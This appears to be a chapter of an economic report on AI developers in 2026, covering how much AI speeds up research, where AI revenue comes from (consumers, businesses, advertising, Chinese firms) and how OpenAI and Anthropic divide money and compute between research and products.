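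Both accounts may be right, since AI could have helped more in November than in the period the report covered. Google also had a different reason for giving each one. A finding of low risk makes it easier to justify releasing a model, while a chief executive's talk of rapid self-improvement may reassure shareholders. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had recently lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day because investors feared it was spending too much on AI.

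### Why fast coding can leave research slow

A simple formula, known as Amdahl's law, explains how AI could write most of a developer's code without speeding up its research much. If AI does a share f of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI can do half the work of a 100-day project 10 times faster, that half takes 5 days instead of 50. The other half still takes 50 days, so the project takes 55 days, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If AI can do 90 percent of the work 10 times faster, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3 times.

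| Share of work AI speeds up (f) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 20 |

If half of the work still needs people or has to wait for experiments to finish, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the pace of research. The 52-fold improvement in Anthropic's test is therefore weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research as a whole. If AI were 10 times faster than people at the work it took on, it would have to take on about 83 percent of the work of Anthropic's staff to produce the fourfold gain they reported.

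Nobody knows the true value of f. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, a LessWrong post, makes this point about office work in general. Published estimates of how much of that work must stay human come from studies of how people spend their time now, and none measures the minimum human time the work requires.

The share can also change. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than people can review it, and it already uses Claude to review code too. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, that Claude does this well, and that ideas as important as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. If that is right, f could become very large even if models never learn to choose good problems.

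### Is research where the value is?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) that the leaders of AI developers expect too much from research. They accept that automating all research and development (R&D) would be very valuable, but think the same technology would be worth even more if people used it for ordinary jobs.

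Erdil and Barnett start with the sources of past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Private R&D contributed about 0.2 points of that, and they put the contribution of public R&D at about the same. Together these explain roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more and better equipment. The United States also spends more on capital investment, about $5 trillion a year, than on private R&D, about $1 trillion. It spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, so there is far more to gain from automating labour broadly.

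Another reason for developers to prefer automating ordinary work is that most of the benefit of research goes to people who don't pay for it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect an agent that can handle office software to earn more than a model that reasons like a Nobel laureate.

They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and writing papers, and judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six, including just one of the five most important. An AI that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs too. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. AI has gone furthest in mathematics, which is nearly all reasoning, while rentosertib still faces years of trials.

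AI research might be an exception, because better AI could produce better AI researchers, who could then improve AI further. Erdil and Barnett reply that researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and that more of one can't fully replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 when a shortage of one input limits output however much there is of the other. One study put it at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, and ideas and experiments mattered equally at the start, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise the pace only about fivefold without more chips. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and that a figure of 1 or more would remove this limit.

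The economists Jones and Tonetti find a similar effect in a model of the whole economy. Automation speeds up growth, but the tasks that people still do become "weak links". By 2040 output is only 4 percent higher than without the acceleration, and by 2060 it is 19 percent higher.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research could still be automated first. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them saves a lot of money even if the AI is expensive to run. In research, an occasional brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones, while a surgeon has to be reliable every time. AI developers also know the work firsthand, have years of records to train on, and face few rules about who may do it. A commenter adds that Erdil and Barnett count only economic output, although curing cancer would be worth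 much more to people than it would add to GDP.

The most important reply is that economic growth may be the wrong measure of national power. Even if ordinary automation adds more to a country's income, automating research on chips, weapons or cyber operations could add more to its strength relative to rivals. Governments under pressure from rivals may well put such research first.

This reply is more convincing for cyber operations and code-breaking than for weapons or chips, which still need factories and so face the bottlenecks that Erdil and Barnett describe.

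## Who pays for AI: consumers, businesses and advertisers

Erdil and Barnett expected developers to earn more from AI that does ordinary office work than from AI that does research. Developers' financial results for 2026 fit that expectation so far. Their revenue is growing fastest from companies that pay for AI to write software and handle office tasks, while most of ChatGPT's roughly one billion users pay nothing.

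### OpenAI's move towards business customers

OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 50 percent more than in the second, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). In March, Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said that about 60 percent of revenue came from consumers and 40 percent from businesses (The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*). On 4 November, Brockman said that businesses now bring in most of the revenue (CNA's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*).

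Perez reports in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* that consumer revenue kept growing while business revenue doubled in the third quarter and total annualised revenue (the run rate, or recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose 70 percent. Perez also gives an earlier business share of 30 percent, but that must date from before the summer. If business revenue had doubled from 30 percent of the total, it would have ended the quarter at about 35 percent. To reach a majority, it must have started at 42 or 43 percent, which is close to Friar's figure.

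Brockman credits OpenAI's recovery to new tools for agents that write code and the release of the frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* cites an analysis of some 120,000 companies that use OpenAI's or Anthropic's tools. Anthropic had three quarters of their spending at the beginning of the year, but by September the two were about even. Price cuts probably helped OpenAI too, but such a large shift suggests that business customers move quickly when a rival's model gets better. A capability lead of a few months can therefore be worth a lot of money. This complicates Altman's view that a site with a billion users would be worth more than the best model, because OpenAI already had the users when its first half went badly.

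Businesses also spend more as they use AI more, because many of them pay by the token instead of a flat monthly fee. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives the list price of Anthropic's Fable 5 as $10 per million tokens that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. At those prices, a programmer whose agents read 10 million tokens and write 1 million each working day would spend $150 a day, or $3,000 in a month of 20 working days. A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month. Spending can rise even when tokens get cheaper. In July, customers of the web company Vercel paid 13.6 percent less per token than before but used 59 percent more tokens, so their spending rose 37 percent.

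### What each ChatGPT user brings in

PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users. Those two numbers and the quarter's $10 billion in revenue allow a rough estimate of how much OpenAI earns per user. The lower rows are based on the assumption that consumers brought in half of that revenue, which is probably close to the true share because businesses overtook consumers during the quarter.

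| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 100 million ÷ 0.085 | About 1.18 billion |
| All revenue per weekly user | $10 billion ÷ 1.18 billion | $8.50 a quarter, or $2.83 a month |
| Consumer revenue per weekly user | $5 billion ÷ 1.18 billion | $4.25 a quarter, or $1.42 a month |
| Consumer revenue per paying customer | $5 billion ÷ 100 million | $50 a quarter, or $16.67 a month |

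The last figure is below the $20 price of ChatGPT Plus, presumably because many subscribers are on the cheaper Go plan. It is approximate, since some of the 100 million may be employees whose companies pay for their accounts.

The share of users who pay has risen. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese article by 张 about research by Epoch AI, cites a report that about 5 percent of 900 million weekly users paid in 2025. That is 45 million people, so the number of paying customers has more than doubled while users grew by about 30 percent.

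Subscriptions would have to grow enormously to pay for frontier research. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. A subscriber at $20 a month brings in $60 a quarter, so closing that gap would take about 180 million more subscribers, even if serving them cost nothing. Nearly a quarter of today's weekly users would then have to pay the full Plus price. Nothing so far suggests that this many people will, at least while free versions remain good enough for everyday tasks such as recipes and letters.

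### Advertising

Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from the other 91.5 percent. It began testing ads in February 2026 and shows them only on the free version and the Go plan, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. Altman had earlier described advertising as a last resort. Ad revenue reached a run rate of $100 million after about two months and $1 billion by the end of August.

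In early December, Sarah Friar put the annualized run rate of ChatGPT ads at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays, but said she did not want to oversell it, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure extrapolates from a single day, the Cyber Monday shopping peak on 30 November, according to *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, so the $2 billion figure is a better guide to an ordinary week.

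In April OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion a year by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). It will almost certainly miss the 2026 target. Even on the generous assumption that ads earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from February to August, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion in December, the total for the year would be about $1.3 billion.

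The second target is harder to judge. At $2 billion a year, ads bring in about $1.90 per free user. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly spent $3.9 billion on inference for people who didn't pay, or about $4.60 each. If that cost has not changed much, ads currently cover less than half the cost of serving free users and leave nothing for research. To reach $100 billion, the same number of free users would have to bring in about $93 each per year. That is conceivable for a large advertising platform, since Google sells more than $80 billion of ads every quarter, but it is about 50 times what OpenAI earns per free user now.

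Chatbots have some advantages as a place to advertise. People describe what they want to buy in some detail, and PYMNTS reports that shoppers who reach a retailer's site from an AI tool are more likely to buy and place larger orders. But OpenAI has had trouble handling purchases itself. Its Instant Checkout feature, which let people buy things inside a chat, lasted six months. OpenAI also promises that ads don't influence answers and that advertisers can't see private conversations. Those promises probably limit what it can charge advertisers, but breaking them could drive users away.

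### Anthropic's large customers

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the same quarter. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and the rest from subscriptions such as Pro and Max, according to Daily Sabah. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Morningstar that businesses account for roughly 80 percent. That figure is an estimate, because Rolfes gave it before Anthropic published its accounts and because individuals also pay for Claude Code themselves. If it is right, consumers paid Anthropic about $3.4 billion in the quarter, less than they paid OpenAI.

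Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes a business that depends on a few very large customers. Within twelve months, the number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000, and about 250 of them pay at least $10 million. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in 2026, which would be about $4 billion in the first half of the year. OpenAI would need 34 million subscribers paying $20 a month to earn that much in six months.

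Consumer businesses rarely depend this heavily on a few customers. Losing one ChatGPT subscriber would barely affect OpenAI's revenue, but Anthropic could lose several percent of its revenue if one of the five customers left. Rolfes called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", since a customer that pays by use can use less. Some large customers have already been surprised by their bills, and he gave Uber as an example.

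### Two ways of counting a sale

On the reported figures, Anthropic earned 70 percent more than OpenAI in the third quarter. Part of that difference comes from accounting. Many companies buy models through an existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a share and passes on the rest.

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains how OpenAI and Anthropic record sales made through cloud partners. If a customer buys $1 of tokens this way, OpenAI counts only its own cut, about 20 cents, as revenue. Anthropic counts the whole dollar and lists the partner's share as a sales and marketing cost. American accounting rules allow both methods. Anthropic argues that it is the seller and the cloud company only a distributor, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the seller. The choice affects revenue and profit margins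 but not profit in dollars, because Anthropic deducts the partner's share as an expense.

The effect on Anthropic's total is large, because cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Its fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in that period, from a very low base, so partners seem to have kept roughly 35 cents of each dollar. If the third quarter was similar, Anthropic's revenue after those fees was about $14 billion. If Anthropic had received only 20 cents of each marketplace dollar, as OpenAI does, it would have been about $10.5 billion, nearly the same as OpenAI's.

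Neither adjusted figure is exact, and some of the fees went to partners other than the cloud companies. Anthropic was probably still ahead, but by less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's own method is the better measure of how much customers spend on Claude. The figure after fees is more useful for estimating how much money is available for research.

### How Chinese developers earn money

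Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI compare six leading Chinese AI companies with OpenAI and Anthropic in *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (October 2026). The six together earn about 10 percent of the two American companies' combined AI revenue, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. 张 gives the annualised figures as of September.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
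|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $65 billion |
| OpenAI | About $40 billion |
| ByteDance | About $4 billion |
| Alibaba | About $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | About $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | About $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | About $1 billion |
| MiniMax | About $0.8 billion |

The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover selling access to models, so they leave out much of what AI earns those companies elsewhere.

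Wu and Ho distinguish five sources of revenue. The first is consumer apps. In China, ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, and DeepSeek has about 130 million. The best data on what such apps earn come from MiniMax, which makes the companion app Talkie and tools for generating video and sound. In the first nine months of 2025, its apps had an average of 27.6 million monthly users, of whom 1.77 million paid. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, was 4.7 percent for the apps and 69.4 percent for MiniMax's sales to developers and businesses. The apps' margin is low partly because their prices are low. A standard subscription to MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8), and Zhipu's chatbot costs 79 yuan (about $11).

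Model access is the second source of revenue, but companies that publish their models' weights can lose much of it to other hosts. On 26 August 2026 Zhipu put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among companies that host models, and published the weights the same day. A day later, 12 other companies were selling the model. The number had reached 26 by 15 September, and eight of them charged less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's tokens on the marketplace fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days, so its daily volume dropped 70 percent even though total use of the model rose 17 percent. Similarly, only about 8 percent of customer spending on DeepSeek's models is estimated to reach DeepSeek, although it keeps a high margin on that part.

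Custom systems for companies and government bodies are the third source of revenue. Zhipu, for example, built models for public transport and flood control in Hangzhou. Such projects brought in 73.7 percent of its revenue in 2025, at a gross margin of nearly 49 percent. But each project needs its own delivery and maintenance, so costs rise along with sales. Zhipu deliberately cut back on these projects as it moved towards selling model access over the internet, and their share of revenue fell to 13.5 percent in the first half of 2026. Older descriptions of Zhipu as dependent on enterprise deployment are therefore out of date.

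The fourth source is licence fees, with which developers try to make money from open weights. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement, and Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. It is unclear whether a court would enforce the licence, because American copyright law generally protects only works by human authors, and an automated process produces the weights.

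The fifth source, indirect earnings, suits the big companies best. ByteDance's video model made short online dramas much cheaper to produce. About 128,000 appeared in the first quarter of 2026, more than 95 percent of them AI-generated, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025. Their producers then buy ads on ByteDance's platforms to find viewers, spending about 120 million yuan ($17 million) a day at the peak. Alibaba gains through its cloud business, whose revenue rose 45 percent year on year in the second quarter of 2026.

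Customers are not paying for all of this work. Zhipu lost $680 million in 2025 on revenue of $104.8 million, according to Fortune (2026). Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI build-out at 15 to 20 percent of American investment. The equivalent figure for revenue is 10 percent, although the two comparisons cover different sets of companies. Investors and the profits of older businesses cover the gap between spending and revenue, so weak sales do not yet prevent Chinese firms from staying within months of the frontier.

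### Character.AI and the limits of a consumer business

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, had little besides consumers to rely on. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* reports that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3 percent of the earlier valuation, subject to a court's approval. Its users' chats were hard to sell because 42 attorneys general objected to transferring them to a new owner.

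Bankruptcy auctions produce low prices, and the lawsuits presumably put off some bidders, so $32 million understates what a healthy companion app would be worth. But in 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's models and hire back its founders, who had been Google researchers. The models and the people who could build them were worth many times more to Google than the app and its audience were to anyone two years later.

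Sora, OpenAI's app for making AI videos, was a less painful failure. It cost an estimated $15 million a day to run, and OpenAI closed it in March 2026 to concentrate on businesses and programmers. At that rate, a year of Sora would have cost $5.5 billion, well above the current annualized revenue from all ChatGPT advertising. OpenAI could carry on without the app, an option that a company with only one consumer product does not have.

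### What users get beyond what they pay

Consumers can benefit from AI even when they pay little or nothing for it. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay for a product and its price. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot but uses an equally good free version gets a surplus of $30 a month, while the developer receives no payment from them.

Consumer surplus does not appear in company accounts, so researchers have to estimate it by asking people. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson offered a sample of Americans varying sums to give up generative AI tools for a month in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). The average sum people would accept was $98. Across about 82 million American users and 12 months, that came to $97 billion for 2024, more than seven times OpenAI's total worldwide revenue of $13.1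 billion in 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a higher figure, $172 billion a year by early 2026.

The method may overstate the benefit, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it and because a few heavy users can pull up the average. It also leaves out harms like those that led to the Character.AI lawsuits. But even a quarter of the estimate would be far more than American consumers paid.

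The estimate also helps explain why revenue is so low. Collis and Brynjolfsson asked about losing every generative AI tool at once. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to a free version of Gemini or Claude, so they would ask for much less than $98 in compensation. No developer can charge for the value of the whole technology while good substitutes are free. A developer with a large lead could charge more, but it would have to offer less for free, and ordinary users would then keep less of the benefit.

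### Which customers ask for safety

The mix of customers also affects how carefully developers build their models. Gertz and Kilcrease argue that companies will shape their products around whoever pays, and that some customers care much more than others about safety. So a government that wants safe AI should also care which market turns out to be most profitable.

Businesses tend to be cautious customers. A bank or a power company wants to understand how a model behaves before letting it make decisions, and its security staff watch for anything odd. If something goes wrong, the company may face lawsuits and trouble with regulators. Gertz and Kilcrease think that competition for these customers could start a race to the top, in which developers win contracts by showing that their models are reliable.

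Consumers ask for less. A person may worry that a chatbot will leak their messages, but not that the same model will help a stranger attack a hospital. Consumers know much less about the product than the company does and, judging by the history of online services, few read the terms. A company that tries to maximise the time they spend on its product may also work against their interests. OpenAI reportedly planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT before putting it on hold in March 2026.

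Laws can require some protections that consumer demand does not produce. In August 2026 the European Union designated ChatGPT a "very large" online platform, the first chatbot to receive the label, according to Mint. OpenAI must therefore identify and reduce risks to minors, users' wellbeing and elections, among other things. American courts are still deciding how far a developer is liable for what its chatbot tells people.

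Governments have the strongest reasons to care about a catastrophe, because they would have to handle the consequences. They can also write safety requirements into contracts, which may then become industry standards. But governments can misuse AI in ways that companies can't, and they may press developers to remove limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

A developer that keeps a model for its own use may see less need for safeguards, and outsiders may never learn what the model can do. But fewer people can misuse the model if it isn't released.

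On this argument, OpenAI's move towards business customers should be good for national security, but the benefit has limits. A bank wants reliable systems and wants its own data to stay private, which gives developers a reason to build models that follow instructions. It has much less reason to care whether another customer uses the same model to design a pathogen. Gertz and Kilcrease themselves call the spillover from business demand to national security imperfect.

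Businesses may also struggle to tell which model is safe. Developers publish reports on their models, but in no standard format and mostly for specialists. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies because they can't estimate the risk. Careful buyers may then avoid AI, while less careful ones may pick the cheapest model that works. Gertz and Kilcrease want the government to require more disclosure, so that companies that want safer models can find them. That would help least with internal models, which have no buyers, so for those they recommend that developers report the most severe risks to the government.

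## How developers divide money and computing power between research and products

Company accounts let outsiders compare what a developer spends on serving customers with what it spends on building its next model. Until 2026, the public had little information beyond leaks. Then the technology writer Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, and Anthropic published its own to sell shares. Both companies spend more on research than on running models for customers, though neither set of accounts clearly separates the two.

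### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates what the rest paid for, and does the same for a year earlier.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
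|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The research figure is a minimum because it is what remains after subtracting the most that serving paying and free users could have cost. It also includes Anthropic staff's own use of Claude, so it covers more than research.

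Anthropic's cost of revenue covers only paying customers, so the cost of free users must be recorded elsewhere. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic spent $120 million on sales, marketing and partnerships in early 2025, almost the same as the estimate of at most $119 million for free access in that period. Tom's Hardware therefore seems to treat free access as a marketing cost.

Revenue grew 14-fold in that year, while the cost of serving paying customers rose 2.3-fold. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. Cheaper inference probably explains part of the improvement. But Anthropic also says customers want more compute than it has, so some of the savings came from not meeting all of that demand.

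Anthropic's computing bill rose roughly 75 percent from the second quarter to the third, to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47 percent, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about half of the bill was for short-term contracts, which cost much more than capacity booked years ahead. Those contracts and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic runs all its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them, so the extra capacity could have gone to customers, research or both.

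### OpenAI's accounts

Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, gives the audited figures for two years.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion | – |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 56% |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion | 22% |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 17% |
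| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | 5% |
| Total costs | $12.48 billion | $34 billion | 100% |

OpenAI spent more on research and development than it earned in both years. (The often-quoted loss of $38.5 billion for 2025 is a poor guide to its spending, because it reflects large paper charges from OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The operating loss was $20.9 billion.)

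OpenAI's 56 percent for research includes other costs, such as researchers' pay, while Anthropic's 66 percent covers only compute, so the two figures are not comparable. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, are a closer match. They totaled $17.2 billion in 2025, of which OpenAI recorded 62 percent as research and development, 35 percent as cost of revenue and 3 percent as sales and marketing.

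Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead puts the 2025 split between research and inference at roughly even. The difference may be because other cloud companies handled more of the inference, or because Epoch works from press reports while Zitron had the audited accounts. Either way, the research share had fallen from 2024, when Epoch AI estimated $5 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference, a 74 percent share for research.

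OpenAI reportedly spent $3.9 billion on inference for free users in 2025, but it is hard to tell where it records that cost. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, rose from 52 percent at the end of 2024 to 70 percent in October 2025. If the margin had been 70 percent all year, serving paying users would also have cost $3.9 billion, leaving $3.6 billion of the $7.5 billion cost of revenue for everything else. That is slightly less than the free users cost, and a lower margin would leave even less. If these reported figures are right, OpenAI must record at least some of the cost of free use under another heading, most likely sales and marketing.

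The Microsoft payments don't fit this very well, because only $527 million of them fell under sales and marketing. If most of the free use is counted there, other suppliers must have provided the computing power. But even if all $3.9 billion were added to the cost of revenue, serving users would have cost $11.4 billion, still well below the research budget.

The spending that AI developers report as research includes a lot of product development. When a developer trains a model to sell, it counts the cost of training as research and only the cost of running the model as product spending. So a developer that cared only about next year's sales would still report a large research budget.

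### What the research compute buys

The final training run, which produces the released model, uses a small part of a developer's research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs used 9.6 percent of research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in the year to mid-2025, and 22.6 percent at MiniMax in the year to September 2025.

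The cost of a training run is the number of chips times the hours they run times the hourly price per chip. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch's estimates range from 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2, the run would cost about $374 million. For most other models, researchers estimate the number of calculations in training and divide by the speed a chip achieves in practice, which is far below its advertised peak. The shares for the two Chinese companies are therefore quite uncertain.

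MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one product, the Hailuo video model, which accounted for about 40 percent of the company's spending on final runs. Without Hailuo, the share falls to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs and leaves in the experiments that led to them.

The rest of the money paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data (training text that models write), tests of ideas that might not work at full scale, unreleased models, and idle chips. Experiments waste more machine time than a carefully planned final run, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so this share of spending overstates the share of actual calculation.

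If most of the cost is finding out what works, a follower that already knows this can catch up for much less and should be able to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Zhipu, also a follower, spent about the same share as OpenAI. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which is fair because it covers only three companies and has wide error margins.

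### Closing Sora

OpenAI closed its Sora video app in March 2026, when computing power was scarce across the industry. Shortly afterwards, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described companies on course to invest nearly $700 billion in a year without buying enough capacity to meet demand. A chip that is making videos can't answer a programmer's request at the same time, so running Sora meant giving up other uses of OpenAI's chips.

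At the estimated $15 million a day, Sora would have cost $450 million a month. Covering that would have taken 22.5 million people paying $20 each, when only about 50 million subscribed to any OpenAI product, according to TechSpot. An app that people could easily do without was very unlikely to attract that many. The estimate may be too high, since a year at that rate would equal nearly three quarters of OpenAI's entire cost of revenue in 2025. But even at a third of that cost, Sora would have needed millions of subscribers.

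With a compute margin of 70 percent, each dollar spent on computing for paying users brings in about $3.30. If OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to those users, the $15 million a day it spent on computing for Sora could have brought in up to $50 million a day. Video models also take compute to train, and Epoch's estimated range for Sora Turbo, an earlier video model, overlaps its range for GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model of the time.

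OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business customers, so closing Sora was at least as much a choice between two kinds of product as a choice of research over products. It is unclear how many of Sora's chips went to business products or to research, and OpenAI's growth since then has other causes, including a better model.

MiniMax made the opposite choice and spent a large share of its training budget on video, because its video product, Hailuo, brought in almost a third of the company's revenue in 2025.

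### Who pays for the research

Revenue covered about 96 percent of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, up from roughly 35 percent a year earlier. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, the company had about $10.8 billion left, or 66 percent of revenue. This paid for its research compute and most of its remaining costs, leaving an operating loss of $693 million.

In 2025, OpenAI's cost of revenue and its sales and marketing together came to slightly more than its revenue, so investors in effect paid for all of its research. They will probably have to provide much more money. According to the research firm Sacra, the Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more in cash than it would take in from 2026 through 2030.

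Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had $131 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This money lets it sign contracts that its current sales could not support. By early November, its purchase commitments and leases, almost all of them for compute, came to about $895 billion, half of it due before December 2030.

A developer has to order data centres and chips long before it knows how many customers it will have. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic has commitments of $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year, which would not quite cover those commitments even before paying staff. Sales must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the spending, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s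 financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging the growth rate by a single year could bankrupt the company.

Anthropic can leave some of its computing contracts more easily than others. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. But it can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. At full delivery, that deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, so cancelling it would save about $37 billion a year.

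Lenders also fund some of the computing power. In an arrangement called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

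A developer that signs a long contract for computing capacity can still choose how to use it. If demand for its products is weak, Anthropic can use the spare chips for research, but it must still pay for them while they bring in no revenue from customers. If demand is strong, it can move chips from research to products and raise its profits quickly. Even a developer that cares only about research needs sales once it has signed contracts this large, unless its investors are willing to pay for years.

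Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory can also draw on the large profits their parent companies earn elsewhere. Neither parent fully discloses how it divides its chips, so Epoch's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million top-end chips.

### Three motives for the same spending

A developer might spend heavily on research because it wants the power or scientific results that the most capable AI would bring, because it sees research as an investment in future products, or because its rivals are spending heavily and it fears losing customers to them. All three motives would produce a large research budget, but we would expect the developer's other decisions to differ depending on the motive.

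| | Strategic aim | Investment in future sales | Pressure from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release speed | Slow, with the best models kept in-house unless the developer needs the money | Quick, as soon as a model can earn money | Timed to rivals' releases, sometimes too early |
| Product cuts | Anything that neither helps research nor pays for it | Products that earn little per chip | Products that don't help against the strongest rival |
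| Research as revenue grows | Takes most of the extra revenue | Grows more slowly than revenue | Follows rivals' research budgets |

Frequent releases mostly fit commercial motives. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 within a few months. It also released Opus 5.5 in September, which it says costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. A developer that wanted above all to stay ahead would hesitate to release models so often, because rivals can distill each one, though it might still do so to pay for research.

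There are exceptions. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public at first, which cost it sales. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. The delay could reflect a strategic aim, if the company feared that someone would steal the model, or ordinary caution, since a serious accident would also hurt future sales. Pressure from rivals doesn't easily explain it.

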